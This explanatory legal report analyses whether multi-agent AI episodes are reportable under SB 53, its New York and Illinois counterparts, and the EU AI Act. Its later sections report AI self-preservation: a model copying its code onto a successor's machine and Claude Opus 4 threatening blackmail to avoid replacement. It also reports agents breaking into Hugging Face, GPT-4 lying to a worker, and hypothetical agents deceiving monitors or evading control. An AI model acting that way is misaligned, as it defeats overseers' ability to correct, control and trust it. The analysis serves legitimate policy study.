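# Whether multi-agent episodes are reportable incidents under SB 53 and the EU AI Act

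## What incident-reporting laws ask for, and what a multi-agent episode is

Incident-reporting laws require a company to tell a public authority when its product has contributed to a serious accident. Such laws cover airlines, hospitals and medical device makers in the United States, and developers of the most capable AI models now have similar duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires them to report "critical safety incidents" to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The European Union's AI Act requires them to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) lists China and South Korea as the only other jurisdictions that had adopted reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI by November 2025.

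In several episodes since 2024, many AI agents have acted together or on one another. SB 53 and the EU AI Act describe incidents in terms of models and systems, and it is often unclear whether either law requires anyone to report such an episode.

### What a reporting duty is for

A developer can read its own logs, and it knows how its model behaved in tests and which safeguards failed. Officials mostly cannot see this from outside. A reporting duty gives the state some of this information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, describes the effect as a reduction of "information asymmetries between government and industry". The legislature gave much the same reason in the opening findings of SB 53 (archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It found that authorities need prompt notice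 of ongoing and emerging risks, and that developers' voluntary reporting was not consistent or sufficient enough to provide it.

Voluntary reporting schemes in other industries have a mixed record. Wei and Heim compare two American schemes run by NASA, which has no power to fine the companies involved. The aviation scheme has collected more than two million reports since 1975. The railway scheme, which was modelled on it, signed up 23 of about 800 companies. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would behave like airlines, because the developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical information. Bommasani and colleagues point to low compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse vaccine reactions, so making reports compulsory does not guarantee them either.

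Legislators also want reports to serve several purposes. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which covers a separate duty for "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants, lists four aims: early warning, accountability of providers, timely correction and public trust through transparency. Early warning and accountability are hard to combine because a company that expects a fine has a reason to keep quiet. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems pursue both learning and accountability. Both laws make some allowance for this. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission states that a report on a general-purpose model is not an admission of wrongdoing. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law.

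Because of that exemption, an outsider cannot look up whether a developer reported a particular event to Cal OES. The statute calls only for anonymised, aggregated summaries once a year from January 2027. An outsider can still compare the public facts with the legal definition and work out whether a report was due.

### Five questions that every duty answers

The table summarizes who must report under each law, which models are covered, what kinds of event count, how much harm is required, and when the report is due. The California column follows AGORA's copy of the statute. In the European column, the reporting duty comes from Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, and the computing threshold comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

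| Question | SB 53 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports? | Any frontier developer | The provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk |
| About which model? | A foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations | A model whose training took more than 10^25 operations (a presumption), or one that the Commission designates |
| Which event? | One of four kinds of critical safety incident | An incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to a listed harm |
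| Which harm? | Death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk; one kind, deception of the developer, needs no harm yet | Death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment |
| By when, and to whom? | Within 15 days of discovery, to Cal OES; within 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Without undue delay, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

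The European threshold is a tenth of the Californian one, so a model can fall under the European duty alone. SB 53 requires any frontier developer to report incidents, as a California State Assembly analysis of the bill confirms. Some of its other duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

The requirement in the harm row excludes the most events. In safety engineering, a near miss is an event that could have done harm but did not, and near misses are far more common than accidents. One hospital study that Wei and Heim cite found that fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents did major harm and 82% did none. A duty to report only events that did harm therefore leaves out most of the events a regulator could learn from. Bommasani and colleagues nevertheless recommend starting with a tightly defined set of harms and widening it after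 review, because overly broad criteria in other fields have buried useful reports under trivial ones.

Exact wording also matters because companies can use it to avoid reporting. Some American states once exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws. According to research that Wei and Heim recount, companies then did not report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key, and consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in the states that closed the loophole.

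### The people and the programs

Suppose a dental practice in Lyon has bought software to answer patients' messages and book appointments. A French firm sells it under its own name. The software runs on a language model that a large American AI company trained.

The AI company is the developer, and SB 53 makes it a frontier developer if the training passed the threshold. The AI Act uses the term "provider" instead. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official text of the definitions, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name. The example has two providers, the AI company for the model and the software firm for the booking system. Only the AI company can be required to report under Article 55, because that article covers models. The dental practice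 is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. A patient who has a private assistant on her phone make the booking is not a deployer under the Act, since Article 3 excludes personal, non-professional use.

SB 53 has no equivalent of the AI Act's deployer. It defines "deploy" as a developer making a model available to a third party. The software firm and the dental practice therefore have no duty to report to Cal OES, whatever their software does.

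The booking software is an agent, meaning an AI model connected to tools (here a mailbox and a calendar) and run in a loop, so it can act as well as answer. It reads a message, checks the calendar, offers a time, reads the reply and enters the booking. On Monday morning forty patients write at once, and the software starts forty copies, each of which is called an instance while it runs. "Agent" and "instance" are technical rather than legal terms, since neither Article 3 nor SB 53's list of definitions includes them.

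A multi-agent episode is an event whose course depended on several agents acting together or influencing one another. For example, two copies of a booking agent might keep moving each other's patients to free the same slot. Forty copies that each book one patient and never affect one another are not a multi-agent episode.

### Two kinds of collective

In a single-developer collective, all the agents run on one developer's models, and that developer or one operator controls them. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 were one such collective. When the developer runs the agents, the same company holds the logs, can reconstruct what happened, and has to file the report. SB 53 allows for incidents inside a company, since its reporting form must include a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model.

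In a cross-deployer collective, many independent deployers run the agents, often on models from several developers. Suppose thousands of patients across France start using their own assistants to book appointments. Each assistant finds it can get an earlier appointment by holding slots at several practices and cancelling late. The practices' booking agents respond by overbooking. Waiting times grow everywhere, and some people with infections get treatment too late. Each practice sees only its own calendar, and each developer sees only its own model's share of the traffic. This is diffused harm, which is large in total but either small for each deployer or victim or impossible to trace to one model.

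The usual rationale for a reporting duty is that the company knows things the state does not. This applies well to a single-developer collective but poorly to the dentists. Wei and Heim describe a similar problem with agricultural pesticides, which pass through many hands and injure people far from the manufacturer. The United States gathers information on them from farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories, hospitals and most state governments. Wei and Heim expect the distribution of AI systems to become at least as complicated. Bommasani and colleagues accordingly favour mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. SB 53 takes a small step in that direction by also letting members of the public report critical safety incidents to Cal OES. However, the office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's, and a member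 of the public has to explain why the event meets the same definition of a critical safety incident.

### Why a thousand instances may count as one model

SB 53 defines a frontier model by the amount of computing used to train it, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Starting another copy doesn't add to that amount, and the copy has the same weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. A thousand instances would therefore count as one frontier model.

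The AI Act also appears to treat running copies of a model as one model. The European Commission's guidelines, like SB 53, use training computation to identify general-purpose models. According to *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, by the law firm Freshfields, the Commission treats a model as the same model from its first large training run through development, sale and use, unless another company significantly modifies it. Running many copies is a form of use. Neither law states outright that instances do not count separately; this is an inference from how each defines a model.

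Whether copies of a model count as one model can determine whether the harm they cause reaches SB 53's catastrophic-risk threshold of $1 billion in property damage. If a thousand instances each stole $2 million, each would fall far below the threshold, but the model as a whole would have stolen $2 billion. The statute also requires that the damage arise from "a single incident", so even if the copies count as one model, the thefts might not count as one incident.

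Groups that mix models are harder to classify. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report incidents that concern "one or more of its frontier models", which covers a group running on two models from the same company. The word "its" excludes other companies' models. The EU definition refers to "an AI system" in the singular, while the definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) covers a "series of events" and "one or more AI systems". The European Commission quotes the OECD wording in its draft guidance and describes the Act's incident monitoring as seeking alignment with the OECD framework wherever possible. This gives a broad reading of the EU definition some support, but only a little, because the guidance is a draft and expressly does not cover general-purpose models. Article 3 of the Act mentions interaction between AI systems once, in its definition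 of reasonably foreseeable misuse.

### The test for each episode

The same six steps apply to every episode, whichever law is in question.

1. Establish the facts, and note whether they come from the developer, an outside investigator or the press.
2. Identify the harm: deaths, injuries, damage, disruption or breaches of rights, and to whom. Sometimes the answer is none.
3. Find out who controlled the agents and whose models they ran on. This separates the two kinds of collective.
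4. Find out who knew, and when. SB 53's 15 days run from discovery. Article 55 obliges providers to "keep track of" serious incidents as well as report them, so a provider that never looked has a weaker excuse.
5. Go through the legal elements one at a time, because a single missing element is enough to defeat the duty.
6. State the result. An episode is reportable if the public facts satisfy every element, and not reportable if at least one element plainly fails. It is arguable if the answer turns on a disputed reading or on a fact that nobody has published.

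The strength of each result depends on the authority behind it. A decision by Cal OES or the European Commission on an actual incident would be strong authority. The Commission's guidelines are weaker because the Commission describes them as non-binding and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the EU AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A law firm's or scholar's view is an argument without official authority. Where none of these sources exists, the result is an inference from the law's wording.

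### When the duties began

Some of the episodes happened before the reporting duties took effect. This report assesses them as if the duties had already applied, to learn whether the definitions would cover such events. Classifying a 2024 episode as "reportable" therefore does not imply that anyone broke the law.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025). The European dates come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

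| Date of the episode | EU duty for general-purpose models | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2 August 2025 | Not yet applicable | Not in effect |
| 2 August to 31 December 2025 | Applicable, without enforcement | Not in effect |
| 1 January to 1 August 2026 | Applicable, without enforcement | In effect |
| From 2 August 2026 | Applicable and enforceable | In effect |

In the two middle periods, a European provider already had the duty, but the Commission, which alone enforces it, could not yet act on a breach. Under the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the chapter on general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but Article 101, on fines, applied only later. The rules for high-risk systems apply later still, from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

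Providers that placed a general-purpose model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*. If the agents in a late 2026 episode ran on one of these models, it could therefore be open to dispute whether the provider had to report the episode, even if it met the definition of a serious incident.

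## Critical safety incidents under California's SB 53

Section 22757.11(d) of California's Business and Professions Code lists the four kinds of critical safety incident that a frontier developer must report. Slightly shortened and reworded from AGORA's unofficial copy of the enacted law, they are:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or modification or exfiltration (copying out) of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
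2. harm resulting from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk;
3. death or bodily injury caused by a developer's or user's loss of control over a frontier model;
4. a frontier model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

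An event has to match only one of these. The wording on catastrophic risk can be read in two ways, and the same event may qualify under one but not the other.

### How the bill narrowed in 2025

SB 53 followed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would have required outside audits and the ability to shut down a dangerous model. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and commissioned the expert report by Bommasani and colleagues. Wiener then based SB 53 on that report.

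Amendments also narrowed the new bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September. One limited certain categories of critical safety incident to "those that actually result in harm". Others cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped independent audits and excluded models below the computing threshold.

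The committee did not name the categories that no longer cover harmless cases, but they are likely the ones for model weights and loss of control, since both now require "death or bodily injury". SB 53's whistleblower rules, in section 1107 of the Labor Code, define a critical safety incident more broadly. Under that definition, tampering with the weights of any foundation model also counts if it damages property. The broader definition helps determine which employees have whistleblower protection, namely those whose job is to manage the risk of such incidents, but it does not extend the duty to report to Cal OES.

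Both categories require injury, so if nobody was hurt, neither would cover a group of agents that copied its own model's weights to an outside server or ran for a week beyond anyone's control.

### Stolen or altered weights

Anyone who holds a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. SB 53 does not specify who must take or alter the weights, so the culprit could be a foreign intelligence service, an employee or the model itself. The resulting injury does not have to be serious, and one victim is enough. The law also sets no time limit between the theft and the injury. If thieves took the weights in March and used them to hurt someone in November, that injury could make the theft a reportable incident.

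SB 53 requires a developer to report critical safety incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", a broad phrase that the statute does not explain. If agents running on one company's model stole the weights of another company's model, and someone was injured as a result, the incident would pertain to the stolen model and arguably also to the model the agents ran on. On that reading, both companies would have to report it, but this is an inference from the statute's wording.

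### What makes a risk catastrophic

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. It must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of three things:

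- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The list of conduct excludes some very large harms. If thousands of booking agents delay medical treatment across a country, as in the dentists example, the list does not cover their conduct however many people fall ill, because the agents have not attacked or stolen anything and each still obeys its user.

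The human-oversight condition also matters for groups of agents. A person who approves every target before the agents attack it probably provides meaningful oversight, while someone who sets a goal on Friday and looks at the results on Monday probably does not. The law could therefore treat two equally destructive cyberattacks differently because a human supervised one more closely. The closely supervised attack could still qualify if the agents evaded the developer's control, for example by getting around its ban on hacking, but it is unclear whether "evading" covers a model that does what its user wants.

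#### "A single incident" and "a frontier model"

A thousand instances of one model probably count as one frontier model, for the reasons given in the previous section, so the singular "a frontier model" poses little problem for a single-developer collective. If a group mixes models, a developer could argue that no one model engaged in the listed conduct, but this argument looks weak because courts commonly read a singular noun in a statute as including the plural, and SB 53 contains an instruction to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes.

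The requirement of a "single" incident is harder to satisfy. If a hundred unconnected businesses each lose $15 million to their own malfunctioning agents, the losses total $1.5 billion but are difficult to describe as one incident. That description is much more natural if one operator directs the agents at all hundred businesses as part of one plan. SB 53 has no test for cases between these two.

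#### "Materially contribute" and "other software"

The developer's activity must contribute materially to the disaster, but it does not have to be the only or main cause. SB 53 does not specify how large a contribution must be to count as material. It excludes harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software" if the model's contribution was not material.

This exclusion does not exempt all agents, even though they always work with other software, such as browsers, mailboxes and other agents. It applies only where the model's contribution was immaterial, and the main definition already rules such cases out. The exclusion therefore adds little to the law, but developers can cite it when agents from several companies are involved, because each company can treat the others' agents as other software. If models from twelve companies each cause a twelfth of a disaster, each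 company can argue that its share was immaterial. A court might answer that a twelfth of a billion-dollar loss is material. If it accepted the companies' argument, the disaster might not count as a catastrophic risk for any of them.

Two further exclusions apply. The first covers lawful activity of the federal government, and the second covers information that a model outputs if substantially the same information is publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model. The second exclusion protects a developer whose model repeats a textbook, but it would not obviously protect one whose agents carried out an attack described in the textbook, because the risk then comes from the agents' actions.

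#### Lost share value

SB 53 counts both tangible and intangible property, which should include stolen digital money, but it does not count lost share value. The Assembly committee listed this exclusion in its analysis, and the enacted law keeps it in a separate section, 22757.16, which refers to "the loss of value of equity". Section 1107.2 of the Labor Code repeats it for the whistleblower rules.

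The clause could decide a case involving a listed company. Suppose agents steal $200 million from a bank, and its shares then lose $3 billion in value as customers leave. Only the $200 million counts, which is far below the threshold.

### When has a catastrophic risk materialised?

Suppose a group of unsupervised agents breaks into a payments company and does $40 million of damage before engineers stop them. Investigators conclude that the same attack could foreseeably have cost more than $1 billion. Would the developer have to report this as "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"?

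On the narrow reading, no catastrophic risk materialised. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. A risk normally materialises when the harm in question happens, and here it didn't. The structure of the law also supports this reading. Evading control is one of the three kinds of conduct in the catastrophic-risk definition. If any harm were enough, as on the broad reading, a developer might have to report an escaped model that had only damaged property, which would partly undo the loss-of-control category's requirement of death or injury.

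On the broad reading, the figures describe how bad the event could have been. The category requires "harm", without any adjective, and $40 million of damage is harm. The strongest support for this reading comes from the Assembly committee, which described the purpose of the reporting system as catching potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes". The narrow reading serves this purpose badly because a developer would have to wait for the catastrophe before the harm counted as an incident. The committee also gave the example of a developer detecting that its model helped someone develop a bioweapon, as an incident that calls for urgent notice. Nobody in this example has been hurt yet, so on the narrow reading it would not be an incident unless the model had also deceived its developer.

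The example also fits the broad reading poorly, because that reading still requires some harm. The committee's staff may have drafted it loosely. *SB 53* (2025), an Assembly floor analysis of the 5 September version of the bill, describes the reports as covering incidents "that have materialized", which is consistent with both readings.

The narrow reading fits the statutory definition better, and a committee's analysis is weaker evidence than the enacted text. However, the broad reading has enough support that a cautious developer would have reason to file. Both readings are inferences from the wording and the drafting history. An unsupervised attack with real but smaller harm is therefore arguable in the sense used here if a disaster above the threshold was foreseeable. Otherwise, the event does not qualify under either reading. For example, an agent that tricks one shopper out of $300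 has caused harm, but this hardly shows a material risk of a billion-dollar loss.

### Loss of control

SB 53 does not define "loss of control". The Assembly committee described it as models operating "in harmful ways without the direct control of a human overseer". Under that description, an operator can lose control of a model that does not resist anyone. For example, an operator who starts a thousand agents and cannot find them all to switch them off has lost control of some of them, even if they are all still doing the original task.

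The loss of control must also *cause* death or bodily injury, which sounds stricter than the phrase "materially contribute" in the catastrophic-risk definition. If out-of-control agents take down a hospital's records system and a patient receives the wrong drug, the developer could argue that the hospital caused the injury by having no backup. A loss of control that burns a factory worker's hand would fit the category more easily than one that causes an outage affecting millions of people, because someone's injury would have to be traced to the outage.

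The phrase "loss of control" fits a single-developer collective fairly well, since all the agents run on the same model and someone was supposed to be in charge of them. It fits a cross-deployer collective badly. Each patient with a booking assistant can switch it off at any time, so no one has lost control of any model, even though no one controls the assistants' combined effect.

### Deceiving the developer

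The deception category is the only one that clearly covers near misses, because it does not require injury or damage. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, Ganz and Koch criticise the law because developers need not report the specifics of a risk "until after harm has already occurred". This criticism is broadly right for the other three categories but overlooks the deception category.

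However, this category's conditions are demanding, and they would probably exclude three of the troubling experiments that the Assembly committee described in its analysis. In one, GPT-4 told a human worker that it was visually impaired so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep bots off a website. It deceived the worker, but the category requires deception "against the frontier developer". In another, a model that was due to be replaced inserted its own code on the computer meant for its successor. In the third, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. The exception for evaluations would probably apply to the second and third experiments, because researchers had set up both situations to see how the model would behave. The blackmail was also a threat and not obviously a deception.

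The words "against the frontier developer" also exclude much of what agents could do to one another. An agent that lies to a rival company's agent has not deceived its own developer. Nor has an agent that hides its actions from the business that deployed it, unless it also defeats the developer's monitoring. Developers often use a second AI model to monitor the first, and an agent that fools this monitor has probably deceived the developer, even if no employee read the false message, because the monitoring is the developer's. The same would apply if two agents agreed on a code that the monitor could not recognise. These last two conclusions are inferences, since SB 53 does not define "deceptive techniques".

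The exception for evaluations covers only those "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception. If agents hide their activity from the developer's monitors during a test of hacking or programming skill, the exception should not apply, because the test was designed to elicit something else. A developer could still argue that a broad safety test was meant to reveal any misbehaviour.

The last condition, "materially increased catastrophic risk", means that the whole definition of catastrophic risk applies to this category. The deception must show that a disaster above the threshold has become materially more likely. SB 53 sets no baseline for this comparison, but the natural one is the developer's previous assessment of the model, which large frontier developers must summarise when they release it. A model that lies about whether it ran the tests on a piece of code has deceived its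 developer, but the lie is weak evidence of a higher risk of mass casualties. A thousand instances that jointly hide an attack on outside computers are much more likely to meet the condition. They probably count as one model, so the developer should assess what they did together rather than whether any one instance's lie was serious enough.

### Filing a report

Section 22757.13, which Counsel Stack reproduces as codified, requires the report within 15 days of "discovering the critical safety incident". It is unclear whether the 15 days start when the developer discovers the event or when it discovers that the event meets the definition. After a multi-agent episode, investigators may need weeks to read the logs and establish whether the agents deceived the monitors, so the two dates could be far apart.

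According to *SB 53*, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations raised a related objection in 2025. They argued that companies may not know all the facts within 15 days, and they asked for at least 60 days to correct violations without penalty. The legislature did not add this grace period, but it did let developers amend a report when they learn more. The first report can be very short. It must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. The statute does not require the report to say how many agents took part or which other companies' models were involved. Cal OES may be able to ask for more, since the statute only lists what its form must include.

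A developer that gives the 24-hour notice to the police or another authority must still report to Cal OES within the 15 days, as the Assembly committee explained. The 24-hour duty is flawed because it applies when "a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", so a critical safety incident must already exist. Suppose agents have taken over a chemical plant's controls and an explosion is hours away, but nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged yet. Unless the agents deceived their developer while gaining control, the event does not yet fit any of the four categories of critical safety incident, and SB 53 does not require the 24-hour notice.

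It is also unclear how far "its frontier models" covers models that customers have modified. The industry groups wanted the bill to exempt developers from responsibility for models that unaffiliated companies had substantially modified, but the enacted text contains no such exemption. When a customer retrains a model and deploys it as a group of agents, the developer may therefore still have to report what the group does, if the developer finds out. SB 53 has no procedure for joint reports when several developers' models are involved, and it does not require one developer to alert the others.

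Members of the public use the same online portal as the developers. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the page that links to the portal, promises confidentiality to both groups. It does not explain how the office interprets the four categories or mention the break-in at Hugging Face.

Cal OES and the Attorney General may share confidential reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The yearly public summary will be much less informative, and the Assembly committee expected it to conceal which developer each report concerns.

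Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES, every three months by default, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries could inform the state of an in-house episode that doesn't meet the incident definition, but only if the company had assessed the risk and included the episode.

### Penalties

A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Each such developer has more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of that. The industry groups called $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error.

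The penalty section does not mention smaller frontier developers, so it attaches no penalty if one of them fails to report.

Employees may be a stronger check than the fine. Ganz and Koch point out that employees are protected from retaliation if they report that their company is violating SB 53, which would include failing to report an incident. But an employee has to be reasonably sure that there was a violation, and for many multi-agent episodes that depends on the unsettled questions above.

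### The same definitions in New York and Illinois

The December 2025 version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act set its own threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's, but she and the bill's sponsor compromised on replacing much of it (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). Hochul signed the amending bill, S8828, on 27 March 2026 (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 8828*, 2026).

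In the Assembly's companion bill, A9449, New York's definitions of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" now match California's almost word for word, and section 1423 repeats California's clause on lost share value. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* also concludes that the two states use the same definition of catastrophic risk.

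Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) describes the law as modelled on the other two. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same four categories and the same definition of catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this definition "virtually identical" to the others but includes fraud in its list of crimes, whereas the Act, like California's, mentions only murder, assault, extortion and theft, including theft by false pretense.

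The two laws differ more in their reporting procedures than in their definitions. The New York column follows A9449. Both effective dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's articles on the two laws, and the article on New York's is *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
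| Who receives reports? | Cal OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Ordinary time limit | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| When does the time start? | On discovering the incident | On determining that an incident occurred, or on learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | On learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
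| First yearly summary due | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

California, New York and Illinois all require 24-hour notice of imminent danger. The "reasonable belief" wording in New York and Illinois removes most of the doubt about when the reporting period starts, because a developer cannot wait to finish its investigation. New York also has heavier penalties, up to $3 million for each violation after the first. But its law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it expressly preserves a large developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. In a group of agents from several companies, every developer could make that argument.

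From January 2027, one multi-agent episode could therefore require reports in three states, with the first due within three days. But because the definitions are the same, an episode outside California's four categories will normally also fall outside the other two laws.

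## Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. Under Article 55(1)(c), providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk must report to the AI Office. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk AI systems must report to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules in the country where the incident occurred. Article 3(49) defines "serious incident" for both duties.

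Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and serving as a safety component in a lift or a medical device. A general assistant that browses the web, writes code or exchanges messages with other agents usually has no such purpose, and a dental practice's booking agent probably doesn't either. Most multi-agent episodes will therefore fall under Article 55 or under neither article, since Article 73 covers only high-risk systems. Article 73 is still useful because the Commission has explained its terms in much more detail than those of Article 55.

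| | General-purpose models | High-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 55(1)(c) | Article 73 |
| Who reports? | The provider of a model with systemic risk | The provider of the system, or the deployer if it cannot reach the provider |
| To whom? | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | The market surveillance authority where the incident occurred |
| Time limit in the Act | "Without undue delay" | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
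| Main guidance | Code of Practice and Commission guidelines, July 2025 | Draft guidance, September 2025 |
| Applies from | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

### The four harms

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" one of four harms. Slightly reworded, they are:

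- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- (b) serious and irreversible disruption to the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- (c) a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition sets no minimum number of victims or financial loss, so it covers much smaller events than California's definition of catastrophic risk. One person's hospitalisation can be enough, because the European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 counts it as serious harm to health. The guidance also counts psychological illness that keeps a person from significant life activities.

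Disruption of infrastructure has to be both serious and irreversible, which excludes most outages. The draft's examples of irreversible disruption include damage that requires rebuilding physical infrastructure and the loss of patient or financial records that nobody can reliably restore. If a group of agents locked a hospital out of its records for a week and the records came back intact, the disruption would probably not qualify, but it would if the agents had corrupted the records beyond repair.

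The third harm does not include the word "serious", but the draft limits it to breaches that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale", meaning rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter protects personal data, so this is the harm most likely to apply when agents copy the records of thousands of people. An agent has no legal duties of its own, so someone else, such as the agents' operator or the company that lost the data, would have to have broken the law.

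Under the draft, the test for property damage is whether it prevents the owner from using the property for its intended purpose. The cost of the damage is not decisive, but it should exceed 5% of the purchase price. The draft doesn't discuss theft, and the test suits a wrecked machine better than an emptied bank account. A large theft would probably count because the owner can't use the stolen money, but this is an inference.

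### What counts as an incident or malfunction

The draft defines an incident as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs, and a malfunction as a failure to work as intended or to perform as well as the provider's technical documentation specifies. It says providers should not draw a strict line between the two, and gives "unexpected system behaviour" as an example. Agents leaving a test environment to attack outside computers would easily fit these definitions.

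It is less clear whether deliberate misuse counts as a malfunction. The draft defines a malfunction by reference to the provider's intentions. If a group of agents robs a company on a criminal's instructions, the provider presumably intended the model to refuse, even though the agents did what their user wanted. The Code of Practice, discussed below, also requires providers to describe any "failures or circumventions" of their safeguards when they report an incident, which suggests that its drafters expected reports about misuse.

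In the dentists example, different deployers run the agents, and each agent works as its maker intended. Because no system deviates from its plan, there may be no incident or malfunction to report under the draft's wording, however many people are harmed.

### "Directly or indirectly leads to"

Under the draft, an incident causes a harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without the incident. Lawyers call this a but-for test. The draft also counts secondary effects. In one of its examples, an AI system misreads a medical image, a physician relies on that reading and chooses the wrong treatment, and the patient suffers. The system has indirectly caused the harm, even though the physician's decision came in between.

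The same reasoning should apply when the intermediary is another agent. If one hospital's agent sends another hospital's agent a false test result, and the second agent cancels an operation because of it, the first agent's error has indirectly led to any resulting harm to the patient. The draft does not discuss such a case.

The test has no minimum share of responsibility. A contribution of 1% counts if the harm would not have happened without it, which makes the test broader than California's requirement that a model "materially contribute" to a disaster. But it can fail when there were more causes than the harm required. Suppose twelve agents from twelve companies flood an emergency service with requests, and any ten would have been enough to bring it down. The service would still have failed if any one agent had been absent, so each provider can deny that its agent caused the failure.

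The words "in its concrete form" partly answer this. If only eleven agents had been involved, the service might have failed a few minutes later, and a patient who died might have got through. A provider would need detailed evidence to show this. The problem mostly disappears if all twelve agents run on one company's model, because they probably count as one model and the service would not have failed without it.

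The draft also limits causation to cases in which people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and it excludes incidents caused by unexpected uses or unexpected user errors. The Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse includes interaction with other AI systems, so a provider could not exclude an incident merely because another company's agent triggered it. The provider would have to argue that the interaction was unforeseeable. The draft's examples each involve one system, and critics have objected that the guidelines assume a single agent.

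### Does a model have incidents?

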